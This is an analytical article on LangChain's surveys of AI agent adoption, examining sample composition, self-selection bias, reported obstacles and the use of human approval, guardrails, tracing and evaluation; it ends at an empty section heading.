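# LangChain's surveys of AI agent adoption

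## The surveys, the company behind them and the people who answered

LangChain, a San Francisco company that sells tools for building and monitoring AI agents, has published two surveys of how people in industry use them. An AI agent is, roughly, software in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses what the program does next. In *State of AI Agents* (2024), about 51% of respondents had agents in production, meaning in real use, not only in trials, and they named the quality of the agents' work as the main obstacle to running more. In *State of Agent Engineering*, conducted in late 2025, 57% of respondents had agents in production and 89% had some way of seeing what their agents were doing.

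Both reports are based on people's answers about their own workplaces. A third LangChain publication, the similarly titled *State of AI 2024 Report* (LangChain, 2024), uses counts of activity recorded by the company's own software rather than survey answers.

### LangChain and its products

LangChain began in October 2022, when Harrison Chase released a free, open-source package of components for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Chase and Ankush Gola founded the company a few months later, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). In 2024 the company added LangGraph, a second open-source framework, for programs that loop back or branch depending on the model's results.

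LangChain's commercial product is LangSmith, which developers use to trace and evaluate agents. Tracing records each step and tool call an agent makes for later inspection, and evaluation scores how well the agent did. LangChain raised $300m at a $3bn valuation in November 2026, and Dina (2026) reports in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* that the money will go into LangSmith. LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith.

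Tracing and evaluation are also two of the practices that the surveys measure. LangChain is open about the connection, and the 2025 report closes with an invitation to try LangSmith. The commercial interest is more likely to affect the choice of questions and the commentary than the numbers, and it is not a reason to think that anyone altered them. In the commentary, both high and low figures can help sell the product. LangChain calls observability (any means of seeing what an agent is doing), at 89%, "table stakes", which implies that a company without it is behind. It describes testing agents on prepared cases, at 52%, as "still catching up", which implies that companies have more work to do.

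### What LangChain means by an agent

The 2024 report defines an agent as software in which a large language model decides the control flow, meaning which steps the program carries out and in what order. The model makes at least some of these choices while the program runs, whereas in ordinary software a programmer fixes them in advance.

That definition is broad, and LangChain treats it as a spectrum, like the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Chase had explained the idea in June 2024 in LangChain's *What is an agent?*. A router is at the low end. The model reads an input and picks which of several ready-made paths should handle it; for example, it could sort customer emails between billing and technical support. Voyager, a research system that learned to play Minecraft by building, storing and reusing its own tools, is near the high end. Chase conceded that a router with two paths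 fits the definition but falls well short of what most people mean by "agent".

The company has kept the definition. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, restates it for LangChain and lays out six levels: hand-written code, a single call to a model, a fixed chain of calls, a router, a "state machine" and a fully autonomous agent. In a state machine the model can also decide whether to loop again or stop. Ou counts a system as an agent once the model chooses the next step, so the router is the lowest level that qualifies.

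A respondent who reported an agent in production in 2024 might have had in mind an email sorter or a system that writes and runs code for hours. LangChain gives no breakdown by level of autonomy and does not say whether people saw the definition of an agent before they answered. Sequoia Capital, an investor in LangChain, predicted in *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* that useful agents would cluster between these extremes, with the model handling much of the control flow within limits that developers set. That may well describe the typical respondent's agent too, but LangChain's published figures cannot confirm it.

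LangChain retitled its second survey and introduced the term "agent engineering" for the repeated work of turning language models into reliable systems. A week after the survey closed, the company published a longer account, LangChain's *Agent Engineering* (2025), which describes a cycle of building, testing, shipping, observing and refining. LangChain argues that a team cannot foresee every case before release, because users can type anything and a model may respond differently from one run to the next, so it has to release the agent to users, trace what happens, score the results and fix what fails. The company presents this work as a set of responsibilities shared by engineers, product managers and data scientists, not as a new job title.

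Tracing and evaluation are thus part of the definition of agent engineering, and the same article offers LangSmith as "our agent engineering platform". A survey of agent engineering therefore measures, to a fair extent, how far people follow a method that LangChain recommends and sells tools for, though it may still be a good method. The 2025 report defines agent engineering but doesn't define "agent", so any comparison with 2024 assumes that respondents understood the word in much the same way both times.

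### The two samples side by side

LangChain describes the 2025 edition as a public survey, open from 18 November to 2 December 2025, with 1,340 responses. For the 2024 edition, it reports only "over 1,300" professionals and gives no fieldwork dates. One copy of the 2024 report is dated 12 June 2026, which could mislead readers, since the text refers to 2024 throughout and the report was already public by early December 2024.

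| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | over 1,300 | 1,340 |
| **Industry** | | |
| Technology | 60% | 63% |
| Financial services | 11% | 10% |
| Healthcare | 6% | 6% |
| Education | 5% | 4% |
| Consumer goods | 4% | 3% |
| Manufacturing | not listed | 3% |
| **Company size** | | |
| Fewer than 100 people | 51% | 49% |
| 100 to 2,000 | 22% | 33% (18% up to 500, 15% above) |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 11% | 9% |
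| More than 10,000 | 16% | 9% |

In both years the typical respondent worked in technology, and about half worked at a small firm. The samples from individual industries outside technology are small. Of 1,340 respondents, about 80 (6%) worked in healthcare and about 40 (3%) in manufacturing. Companies with more than 10,000 people contributed about 120 responses in 2025. Even if those 120 were a random sample, a percentage based on them would have a margin of error of up to nine points either way.

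The mix of industries barely changed between the two editions, but the mix of company sizes shifted. The share of respondents from companies of 100 to 2,000 people rose by half, while the share from the largest companies fell from 16% to 9%. Adoption varies with company size in both surveys, so this shift can change the overall adoption rate even if no company changes its use of agents.

Some of the questions differ as well. In 2024 LangChain asked respondents which tasks they thought agents were "best suited to perform today". They could evidently pick several, since the percentages add up to far more than 100. In 2025 it asked what they mainly used agents for and allowed only one answer. A fall in a category's percentage between the two years therefore means very little.

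The 2024 question on adoption was "Does your company currently have agents in production?" Each respondent therefore answered for a whole company. Someone at a twelve-person start-up probably knows the answer, but someone at a company of 10,000 may know only about nearby teams, and could answer yes because one department has a single agent.

### What the reports leave out

Neither report explains in its text how LangChain found its respondents. Neither mentions weighting, the usual correction when a sample has too many of one kind of company and too few of another. The reports also omit a response rate, which may be impossible to calculate for a public survey because nobody can count the people who saw the link and ignored it. They mention engineers, product managers, business leaders and executives, but not how many of each responded or which countries they work in.

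LangChain also does not say whether it counted several people from the same company, so the 1,340 responses could come from nearly as many companies or from many fewer. In the 2025 summary of findings, LangChain writes that 89% of "respondents" have observability, but further down the page it writes 89% of "organizations". The data as described support only the statement about respondents.

Neither report defines "in production", so respondents decided for themselves what counted. An agent that three colleagues use to search the company wiki could qualify, and so could one that answers a bank's customers all day.

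The missing account of recruitment is the most serious of these gaps, because a large sample does not make up for it. If LangChain had drawn its 1,340 respondents at random from a known population, the margin of error would be under three points. But that calculation assumes that everyone had the same chance of ending up in the sample. LangChain's respondents chose to answer, and people who work with agents have more reason to fill in a survey about agents than people who do not.

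A made-up example shows how much a difference in response rates can matter. Suppose there are 100,000 companies with one potential respondent each, and 20% of the companies have agents in production. If 5% of the people at those companies answer the survey, but only 1% of the people at the others do, the survey gets 1,000 answers from the first group and 800 from the second. It would then find that 56% of respondents have agents in production, when the true figure for companies is 20%. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same way would reduce the margin of error, but the result would still be 56%.

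More generally, if *p* is the true share of companies with agents, and people at those companies are *r* times as likely to answer, the survey will report

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

Nobody outside LangChain can work out *r*, and quite possibly nobody inside can either. It may also change from year to year. If the true share stayed at 20%, a rise in *r* from about 4.2 to about 5.4 would be enough to raise the reported figure from 51% to 57%. Adoption very likely grew between the two surveys, but the surveys alone cannot be used to separate that growth from a change in who answered.

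Weighting the responses could correct for too many technology firms or too few large ones, but not for the likelihood that, among technology firms of the same size, those already building agents were keener to take part.

It is harder to tell how closely the respondents are tied to LangChain. *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025), a summary of the 2025 results posted online that December, says they came predominantly from the company's own ecosystem. LangChain has not said so, and the claim looks like an inference, though a reasonable one. When asked in the 2025 survey which agents they used most from day to day, respondents named coding assistants most often by far, and LangChain reports that many were building custom agents on LangChain and LangGraph. But these were write-in answers, and the company gives no percentage for them.

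Docker, which makes software for packaging and running applications, has been more open about this kind of problem. In its report, *The State of Agentic AI Report*, 60% of organisations have agents in production, a figure close to LangChain's. Docker notes that it deliberately surveyed developers and other technical staff, so adoption may look high compared with the broader market. LangChain's reports have no similar note, though a short one would have saved readers some confusion.

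### The 2027 edition

In November 2026 LangChain was collecting answers for a third survey, which it plans to publish as the 2027 edition. The company itself promoted the survey and offered respondents a chance to win merchandise. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

The call for answers is one of the few signs of how LangChain recruits respondents. A company's announcements mostly reach people who already follow it, and a prize of LangChain merchandise appeals mainly to people who like LangChain. It is unknown whether the company found its respondents the same way in 2024 and 2025, though nothing in either report suggests a more selective method.

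## How many respondents run agents, and what holds deployment back

In 2024 about 51% of respondents said their company had agents in production, and in late 2025 57.3% did. LangChain calls this "clear growth" and concludes that most organisations are now asking how and when to release agents, not whether to. The 6.3-point rise is unlikely to be due to random sampling error or the change in the mix of company sizes, but a change in who chose to answer could account for all of it.

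### Testing the rise

Two surveys of different people rarely give identical results, even when nothing has changed between them. The standard error of the difference measures how large a gap chance tends to produce. With roughly 1,300 answers in 2024 and 1,340 in 2025, it is

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 1,300 + 0.573 × 0.427 / 1,340) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, which gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 10.1 points. Zero is well outside it. If the true share had stayed the same and both samples were random, a gap this wide would appear about once in a thousand pairs of surveys.

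The shift in company sizes needs a separate check. In 2025, 50% of respondents at companies with fewer than 100 people had agents in production, against 67% at companies with more than 10,000. LangChain's commentary gives no rate for the companies in between, but the overall figure implies one. Small companies supplied 49% of the answers, the largest companies 9% and everyone else 42%, so the rate *m* for the middle group has to satisfy

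0.49 × 50 + 0.42 × *m* + 0.09 × 67 = 57.3,

which makes *m* about 64%. The next step is to work out what the 2025 survey would have found if its respondents had been spread across company sizes as they were in 2024.

| Company size | Agents in production, 2025 | Share of 2025 sample | Share of 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 people | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| 100 to 10,000 | 64% (implied) | 42% | 33% |
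| More than 10,000 | 67% | 9% | 16% |
| **Overall rate with this mix** | | **57%** | **57%** |

Using the 2024 shares gives 0.51 × 50 + 0.33 × 64 + 0.16 × 67, or about 57%. The total hardly changes because the 2025 sample has a smaller share of people from the largest companies and a larger share from the middle group, where the rate is nearly as high. The mix of companies within that broad middle group also shifted, but even if those above 2,000 people had a rate ten points above or below the group's average, the reweighted total would change by only about half a point.

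A change in the mix of industries is unlikely to be the explanation either. Technology's share of respondents rose only from 60% to 63%, and in 2024 LangChain found similar adoption rates inside and outside the technology industry.

Neither calculation rules out a change in self-selection, since respondents keener on agents would raise the reported rate within every size group. About 770 of the 1,340 respondents in 2025 had agents in production. Without about 170 of them, the share would have been 51%. The whole rise could therefore have come from the survey attracting 170 more people with working agents than it would have done a year earlier, perhaps because LangChain had gained customers in the meantime.

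### Large and small companies

In 2024, respondents from companies with 100 to 2,000 people were the most likely to run agents, at 63%. The overall rate was 51%, which implies an average of about 48% for everyone else. In 2025 LangChain reported that large enterprises were "leading adoption", but the evidence that they had overtaken mid-sized companies is thin. Only about 120 respondents that year came from companies with more than 10,000 employees, and the difference between their 67% and the implied 64% for mid-sized companies amounts to about four of those respondents.

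The evidence that the smallest companies lag is much stronger. They trail the largest by 17 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 26 points if we again treat the samples as random.

LangChain suggests that large organisations move faster from pilots to lasting systems, perhaps because they invest more in platform teams, security and reliability. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* gives a similar explanation, that reliable agents require expensive infrastructure. Both are plausible, but a simpler reason to expect the same pattern is that the survey asks whether a company has any agents in production, and a large company has more places where one might be running.

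Suppose one team in twenty has an agent, regardless of company size. A company with one team then has a 5% chance of having an agent somewhere. A company with twenty teams has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the teams decide independently. Its employees would answer yes far more often, even though each team is no more likely to have an agent. The published rates therefore don't show that a typical team at a large company is more likely to have an agent than a typical team at a start-up.

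Small companies also seem to be about as interested in agents as large ones. In 2025, a further 36% of respondents at companies with fewer than 100 people were developing agents they planned to put into production, compared with 24% at companies with more than 10,000. Including respondents who already had agents in production brings the totals to 86% and 91%, a much smaller gap than for production alone.

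### Plans to deploy agents

In the 2024 report, 78% of respondents "have active plans" to put agents into production soon. In the 2025 report, 30.4% were developing agents with concrete plans to deploy them. These figures measure different things, so the lower 2025 figure is not evidence of a decline in plans to deploy agents. LangChain presents the 30.4% as separate from the 57.3% who already had agents in production. The 78% must include some of the 51% who already had agents in production in 2024, because the two figures add up to 129%.

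If both 2024 figures are shares of all respondents, they must overlap by at least 29 points, meaning that many companies had one agent in production and were developing another. LangChain may instead have asked the second question only of people whose companies had no agent yet, in which case the 78% is a share of the remaining 49%.

In its 2024 report, LangChain found that 89% of respondents at technology companies, and 90% of those elsewhere, had agents in production or planned to. Subtracting the 51% who already had them leaves about 38% who planned to but hadn't yet, which is a fairer figure to compare with 30.4% under either reading.

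| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in production | 51% | 57% |
| None in production yet, but planned | about 38% | 30% |
| Neither | about 11% | 12% |

On this comparison, the share of respondents with agents in production rose, the share with plans for them fell, and the share with neither barely changed. Some companies may have finished agents they had been building, but LangChain did not follow the same companies from one year to the next, so the surveys cannot show whether this happened.

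The comparison is also a reason to be careful about using stated plans as a forecast. If the two samples had come from the same companies, and every company that planned an agent in 2024 had released it within a year, the share with agents in production would have been about 89%, rather than the 57% reported.

### What respondents use agents for

In 2024, the tasks respondents most often said agents do best were research and summarisation (58%), personal productivity or assistance (53.5%) and customer service (45.8%). LangChain calls these the "top use cases", but they are opinions that people who have never deployed an agent can also give. In 2025, respondents named their own main use. Customer service came first at 26.5%, followed by research and data analysis at 24.4% and internal workflow automation at 18%.

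Customer service fell from 45.8% to 26.5% but moved from third place to first. The fall is uninformative because the question changed. That change could also explain the new order, since people may judge agents well suited to research but have a support desk that uses them more. The categories changed too. "Data analysis" replaced "summarisation", and personal productivity has no obvious counterpart among the leading answers in 2025.

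LangChain takes the wider spread of answers in 2025 as a sign that adoption "may be diversifying", but the same companies would give different distributions of answers to the two questions.

The company also interprets the popularity of customer service as a shift towards putting agents directly in front of customers, but a customer service agent may equally well draft replies for an employee to check and send. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked more directly who the users were in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams at length. Of the systems for which they had an answer, 52% mainly served employees and 40% mainly served outside customers. Several teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is close by to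 catch them.

That caution may also explain why the largest companies in LangChain's 2025 survey put internal productivity first, at 26.8%, ahead of customer service at 24.7%. But the survey had so few respondents from companies of that size that the gap amounts to two or three people.

### The main obstacles

When LangChain asked in 2024 for the "biggest limitation of putting more agents in production", respondents named the quality of the agents' performance more than twice as often as cost or safety. At small companies 45.8% chose quality and 22.4% chose cost, which came second. (The 45.8% for customer service is an unrelated figure that happens to be the same.)

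Quality was again the most cited barrier in 2025, named by about a third of respondents (32% in the summary of findings). The 45.8% from 2024 can't be used to judge whether quality had become less of a problem, because it covers only small companies, and LangChain's 2024 commentary gives no percentage for the whole sample.

Quality is particularly hard for agents because they work in steps, and a mistake in one step can spoil the rest. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This is a simplification, because real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. But several teams told Pan and colleagues that errors grew with the complexity of the task, especially when an agent had to combine different kinds of data.

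The written answers to LangChain's surveys suggest some reasons for the rankings. In 2024 many people said they lacked the technical knowledge to build and test agents, or the time to make them reliable. Several engineers had trouble explaining to colleagues what an agent could do and why it behaved as it did. In 2025 respondents at the largest companies wrote about inconsistent outputs and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They also mentioned context engineering, which means deciding what information to give the model at each step.

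Latency, the time an agent takes to respond, came second in 2025 at 20%. According to LangChain, an agent that takes more steps can produce better work, but the user waits longer. How much the wait matters depends on the job. A phone caller will notice a pause of a few seconds, whereas 66% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues may take minutes or longer. LangChain says latency has "emerged" as a challenge, but its 2024 commentary gives no figure for it, so the size of any increase is unknown.

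At companies with more than 2,000 people, security took second place instead, with 24.9%. That group has about 240 respondents, so the figure is imprecise, but it does show that security is a common obstacle at large companies. In 2024 LangChain reported that "safety" concerns were prevalent at larger companies, which have regulations to follow and client data to protect. Those are largely matters of security and compliance, so the two labels probably overlap. Neither report defines them, so inferring a trend from "safety" to "security" would be guesswork.

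LangChain reports that cost became a less common concern in 2025, which it attributes to cheaper models and greater efficiency, but its commentary gives no percentage for cost that year. More recent evidence suggests that concern about cost has grown. The investment firm Amplify Partners, in *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), describes cost as having gone "from footnote to primary driver". Of its respondents, 40% said that cost regularly shapes how ambitiously they use AI. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey of 1,048 people, adds that another 36% said it sometimes does. Cost ranked second to quality among teams' concerns when monitoring live systems.

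The two surveys can both be right, since a team can name quality as the main thing stopping it from releasing more agents and still choose a smaller model to save money. The surveys also had different respondents, and Yaron does not present the results as estimates for the whole industry. Still, LangChain's finding applies to late 2025, and cost may no longer have been a fading concern a year later.

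### What "quality" covers, and what that means for safety

LangChain uses "quality" broadly. In its 2025 report, the term covers accuracy, relevance, consistency, and whether an agent keeps to the right tone and follows brand or policy guidelines. This includes much of what other people would call safety.

A respondent who worries about agents making harmful mistakes could reasonably choose "quality" in LangChain's survey, and the published results would not distinguish that person from one who finds an agent's prose too stiff. For example, an insurer's agent might approve a claim that the policy excludes, or tell a customer that a treatment is covered when it is not. The agent would have made a factual error and broken the company's rules, both of which LangChain counts as poor quality, and it might also have harmed someone. KDnuggets points out that once an agent can act, a hallucination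 can lead to a wrong action, such as booking the wrong flight, as well as a wrong statement.

Respondents to the 2024 survey named only their biggest limitation, so the results don't show their second or third concerns. If every respondent considered safety a serious problem but most considered quality a slightly bigger one, safety would still get a low percentage. Respondents were also answering a question about what prevents companies from running more agents, not about what might go wrong with the agents they run.

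A team may rank safety low because it has already restricted its agents. In interviews by Pan and colleagues, teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security and got security indirectly through system design, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. Such a team has given up some of what the agent could do and no longer sees security as its main obstacle. Priorities in the same study's survey followed a similar order to those in LangChain's, with 38% of practitioners giving top priority to core technical performance, which includes reliability and robustness, 17% to compliance and 3% to governance.

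A similar explanation may apply to the Amplify survey, in which only one in five respondents named reliability among their top three considerations when choosing a model. Yaron guesses that the models under consideration were already reliable enough, so people chose between them on other grounds. That would explain how reliability could be essential and still rank low.

Even so, the low rank of safety doesn't show that respondents were worried about it. Some teams probably give security too little attention, which is compatible with the interviews by Pan and colleagues. In their survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data, and the researchers describe systematic security mechanisms as an open challenge. LangChain's ranking doesn't distinguish careless teams from those that restricted their agents early on. It also probably misses many companies that decided against agents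 because of the risks.

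## Human approval, guardrails, tracing and evaluation

LangChain's respondents are more likely to be able to see what their agents do than to test them, but neither practice lets a person approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. In 2024 LangChain reported that most teams either limited their agents to reading data or required human approval for bigger actions. Its 2025 commentary does not cover such limits or approvals, so the two surveys cannot show whether people's control over agents' actions changed.

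### How each control would handle a wrong refund

Suppose a shop runs a customer service agent that can read orders, issue refunds and delete customer records. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on a $180 jacket that arrived 75 days ago. The agent mistakenly checks the date of a more recent order and concludes that the customer is entitled to a refund.

| Control | When it acts | What happens to the refund |
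|---|---|---|
| Read-only permission | Before any action | The agent cannot issue it, or any other refund |
| Human approval | Before this action | An employee can refuse it, if they check the delivery date |
| Guardrail | As the agent tries to act | A rule that compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit blocks it |
| Tracing | During and after the action | The money goes out, and the record shows which order the agent read |
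| Offline evaluation | Before release | The shop may find the fault in testing and fix it before customers use the agent |
| Online evaluation | On live use, usually after the action | A grader may flag the refund, in time to prevent similar ones |

Yaron explains that permissions determine which actions an agent has available, while approval determines whether a particular action goes ahead. A shop might let the agent read orders freely, require an employee's consent for refunds over $50 and give it no way to delete records. If the agent is allowed to issue refunds, permissions alone would not catch the mistake with the jacket, because an agent with valid access can still act on a false premise.

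A guardrail catches only what its designers thought to check. A $200 cap per refund, for example, would allow the $180 refund. The rule in the table works because it uses the delivery date from the shop's database, not the agent's conclusion.

Some guardrails are AI models that judge whether an action looks acceptable, and such a model could misread the order too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research papers and open-source systems, then examines five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to rely on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users could not always control those guardrails. Five products are too few to represent the market, but choosing between these two options would be awkward for a busy shop.

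Offline evaluation can miss rare errors. Suppose the agent wrongly grants one refund request in 500, and the shop tests it on 200 typical requests. The chance that the test finds no wrong refund is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. If the shop then releases the agent and receives 1,000 requests a day, it will pay about two wrong refunds a day.

Human review is a form of evaluation that usually happens after an agent has acted, as when an employee grades fifty of last week's refunds. Approval comes before the action, so an employee might have to click a button before a refund is paid. People in the industry call both "human in the loop", which makes surveys on the subject easy to misread.

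### The 2024 answers

In 2024 LangChain asked respondents what controls they had for agents and, separately, what tool permissions their agents had. A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that issues a refund. Tracing and observability tools were the most common control, and LangChain says that most companies also used guardrails. Respondents reported offline evaluation (39.8%) more often than online evaluation (32.5%). In written answers, many added that human experts checked the agents' responses.

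Very few respondents let their agents read, write and delete freely. Most either allowed read-only access or required human approval for actions such as writing and deleting. LangChain's commentary gives no percentages for these answers and groups two different arrangements under "most". With read-only access, the shop's agent could look up an order but would have to pass every refund to an employee, whereas with approval it could handle the whole request and wait for someone to confirm the payment.

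Companies with more than 2,000 people leaned heavily towards read-only access. They also tended to combine guardrails with offline evaluation to catch faults before customers saw them. Companies with fewer than 100 people focused more on tracing than on other controls. LangChain's explanation, based on its conversations with companies, is that small firms prefer to release an agent and look at the data.

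Small companies therefore relied most on a control that reveals a wrong refund after the customer has the money. This can be sensible for a start-up that issues ten refunds a day, because it can read every trace and absorb an occasional $180 loss. A bank, however, must answer to regulators and has far too many transactions for anyone to read.

Among respondents who used controls on agents in production, 51% of those at technology companies used two or more methods, compared with 39% of those elsewhere. LangChain suggests that technology companies may be further along in building reliable agents. But the number of methods is a weak measure of that progress. A company with both tracing and online evaluation could still make a $180 payment that one well-chosen guardrail would have blocked. The count also may not include a company's decision to make its agent read-only, because LangChain asked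 about permissions in a separate question.

### The 2025 answers

| | All respondents | With agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | not given |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

About 220 of LangChain's roughly 770 respondents with agents in production lacked detailed tracing. Most of them had some other form of observability, which might be only a log of completed actions. For example, such a log would show a shop that its agent had paid a customer $180, but might not show that the agent had read the wrong order first.

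The 89% may not be a share of all respondents, although LangChain presents it as one. If it were, about 1,190 people would have observability for their agents. About 720 of them would have agents in production (94% of 770), leaving 470 others. Only about 410 respondents were developing agents that they planned to deploy, so at least 60 people would have been observing agents that they neither ran in production nor had concrete plans to release. Some of them may have been experimenting. Or LangChain may have put the question only to people who had agents or were building them, in which case about 78% of all respondents would have observability.

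Evaluation was much less common. About 175 respondents had agents in production and did not evaluate them. In the whole sample, 70.5% did some evaluation and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use, so about 33% tested only before release. A company in that group would have to learn of a rare error, like the one with the jacket, from its traces, its accounts or a customer's report.

Both kinds of evaluation were more common than in 2024, when offline evaluation was at 39.8% and online evaluation at 32.5%. An increase is plausible, but its size is uncertain because LangChain described the 2024 figures as covering tests of "LLM applications", a broader category than agents, and did not say whether every respondent answered the question.

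Of the methods for grading an agent's work, human review was the most common at 59.8%, followed by LLM-as-judge, in which a language model does the grading, at 53.3%. LangChain introduces these figures in a passage about organisations that run evaluations. If those organisations are the base, the shares of all respondents are lower:

- human review: 0.598 × 70.5% ≈ 42%
- LLM-as-judge: 0.533 × 70.5% ≈ 38%

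If the base is instead everyone who answered the survey, about 85% (59.8 ÷ 70.5) of those who evaluate agents use human review. LangChain's wording fits the first reading better. On either reading, the figure is about people grading an agent's work, so quoting it as the share of companies where a person approves what an agent does would be a mistake.

Few respondents used older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by how closely its wording matches a reference answer. These metrics would be of little use to the shop, because a message confirming an incorrect refund is worded almost the same as one confirming a correct refund.

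The 2025 commentary gives no figures for tool permissions, human approval or guardrails, so readers cannot tell whether respondents whose agents were read-only in 2024 were letting them issue refunds and delete data freely by late 2025. It does give figures for tracing and evaluation, and LangChain sells tools for both.

### Write access in 2026

The survey behind Yaron's talk, which Amplify Partners ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel in May and June 2026, covered agents' permissions. Notion reports that among respondents who used agents, 10% had read-only agents, 65% had agents that could write data with a human in the loop, and 25% had agents that could write data without approval.

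A year earlier, only 52% of agent users had agents with write access, and Amplify Partners (2025) reported that 13% had agents that could act completely independently. The comparison below assumes that this 13% is part of the 52%.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | 48% | 10% |
| Write access with a human in the loop | 39% | 65% |
| Write access without approval | 13% | 25% |

The share of respondents whose agents could write data without human approval rose from 13% to 25%, and the share whose agents needed approval to write rose from 39% to 65%. Taken alone, the first increase could suggest that people are giving up control over agents, and the second could suggest the opposite. The larger change was that far fewer respondents had agents that could only read data, which is why both shares rose. Among respondents whose agents could write, the share who required no approval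 hardly moved, from 25% (13 out of 52) to 28% (25 out of 90).

These figures have several weaknesses. Different people answered each year, and the 13% covers respondents with agents in production, while the 2026 figures cover anyone who uses agents, which was 95% of the sample, a share Yaron says seems high. Many respondents were engineers, who may well have been thinking of coding assistants that edit files. An engineer can usually undo an edit, but a refund is harder to reverse. About 68% of respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people, compared with about half in LangChain's surveys.

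Human approval was the most common way respondents to the survey managed their agents, at 73%, followed by access controls at 60%. Sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can do no outside damage, stood at 40%, tracing at 38% and automated tests before an action at 32%. Tracing was the top control in LangChain's 2024 survey but ranked well below approval here. The wording may explain much of this difference, since LangChain asked about approval under permissions and may not have offered it as an answer to the question on controls. LangChain's audience also probably includes many users of its tracing product.

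Amplify Partners calls approval and access controls "fairly primitive guardrails", using "guardrails" more broadly than most engineers would. These controls are among the few on the list that could have stopped the $180 from leaving the shop's account.

### How carefully people approve

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person checks the proposed action before agreeing to it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners respond to permission requests from AI assistants, found that their scrutiny ranged from careful review to blanket approval. Of those surveyed, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Two interviewees said they had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with particular agents or models.

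That is a reasonable way to treat a reliable colleague, but it weakens approval as a safeguard against rare mistakes. If the shop's agent is right 499 times out of 500, the employee who approves its refunds will mostly learn that checking is a waste of time.

People do seem to be more careful when an action is hard to reverse. In the same survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive, normally the main disk of a Windows computer. More respondents, 61.7%, said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Read-only access also carries risks, since the shop's agent could give one customer another's address without changing any data. The study relies on what people say about their habits, though, and someone who approves requests without reading them may not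 realise how often they do it.

### Limits on deployed agents

The 2025 study by Pan and colleagues has more detail on how teams restrict agents. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, but cannot change those systems. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Several teams confine agents' writes to a sandbox and run rule-based checks before any change reaches the live system. Some agents that serve outside customers need a person's approval at critical steps.

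In the study's survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Pan and colleagues interpret this as deliberate restraint, and their interviews support that interpretation. But a limit of ten steps does not ensure that a human approves important actions. The shop's agent could find the order, check the returns policy, issue the refund and write to the customer in four steps, and the human who then intervenes might be the customer replying.

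The study also reports that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Respondents could choose several methods, however, so 74% is the share that used human evaluation at all, whether or not it was the main method. LLM-as-judge followed at 52%, and 39% used both. Two of the teams interviewed combine them by having a model score its confidence in each response. Experts then review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. If the scoring happens before the agent acts, this review can prevent a wrong refund, and the random sample can help the team find cases where the model was confident but wrong.

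Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, so the margins of error for these percentages would be about 12 and 15 points even if the samples were random. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and collected the data between April and November 2025. They say their results are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are the stronger part of the study because they show why teams chose these limits.

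### Automated checks in place of approval

A company can also use evaluation to decide whether a change goes ahead, with no person involved. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of this practice by the technology publication VentureBeat. In August 2026, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, and another 24% were building towards it within a year. The combined figure of 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

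Plumb considers whether a different mix of respondents could explain the fall, since people with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. The share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, and Plumb concludes that the surveyed organisations had shifted. That conclusion is too strong, because the two surveys had separate, self-selected respondents and did not follow the same organisations. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys. So many companies are unlikely to have adopted one vendor's product in a month. The August survey probably reached a different set of companies, which could also account for much of the fall.

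The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. It asked only about code and system changes, not an agent's other actions. A company might require an engineer to approve any change to its refund software but still let an agent issue small refunds on its own.

In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that in the past year at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The figure counts organisations with one or more failures, so it does not measure how often tested agents fail. A company that released fifty agents had many more chances to be included than a company that released one.

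## How the figures were quoted and how they compare with other measurements

LangChain found that 57% of its respondents had agents in production, but some writers misreported this as 57% of companies. That cannot be right for companies in general, at least in the United States, where a government survey from about the same time found that only 18% of firms used AI of any kind. Other measurements of agent use range from about 5% to 60%, depending on who took part and what counted as an agent.

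### From respondents to companies

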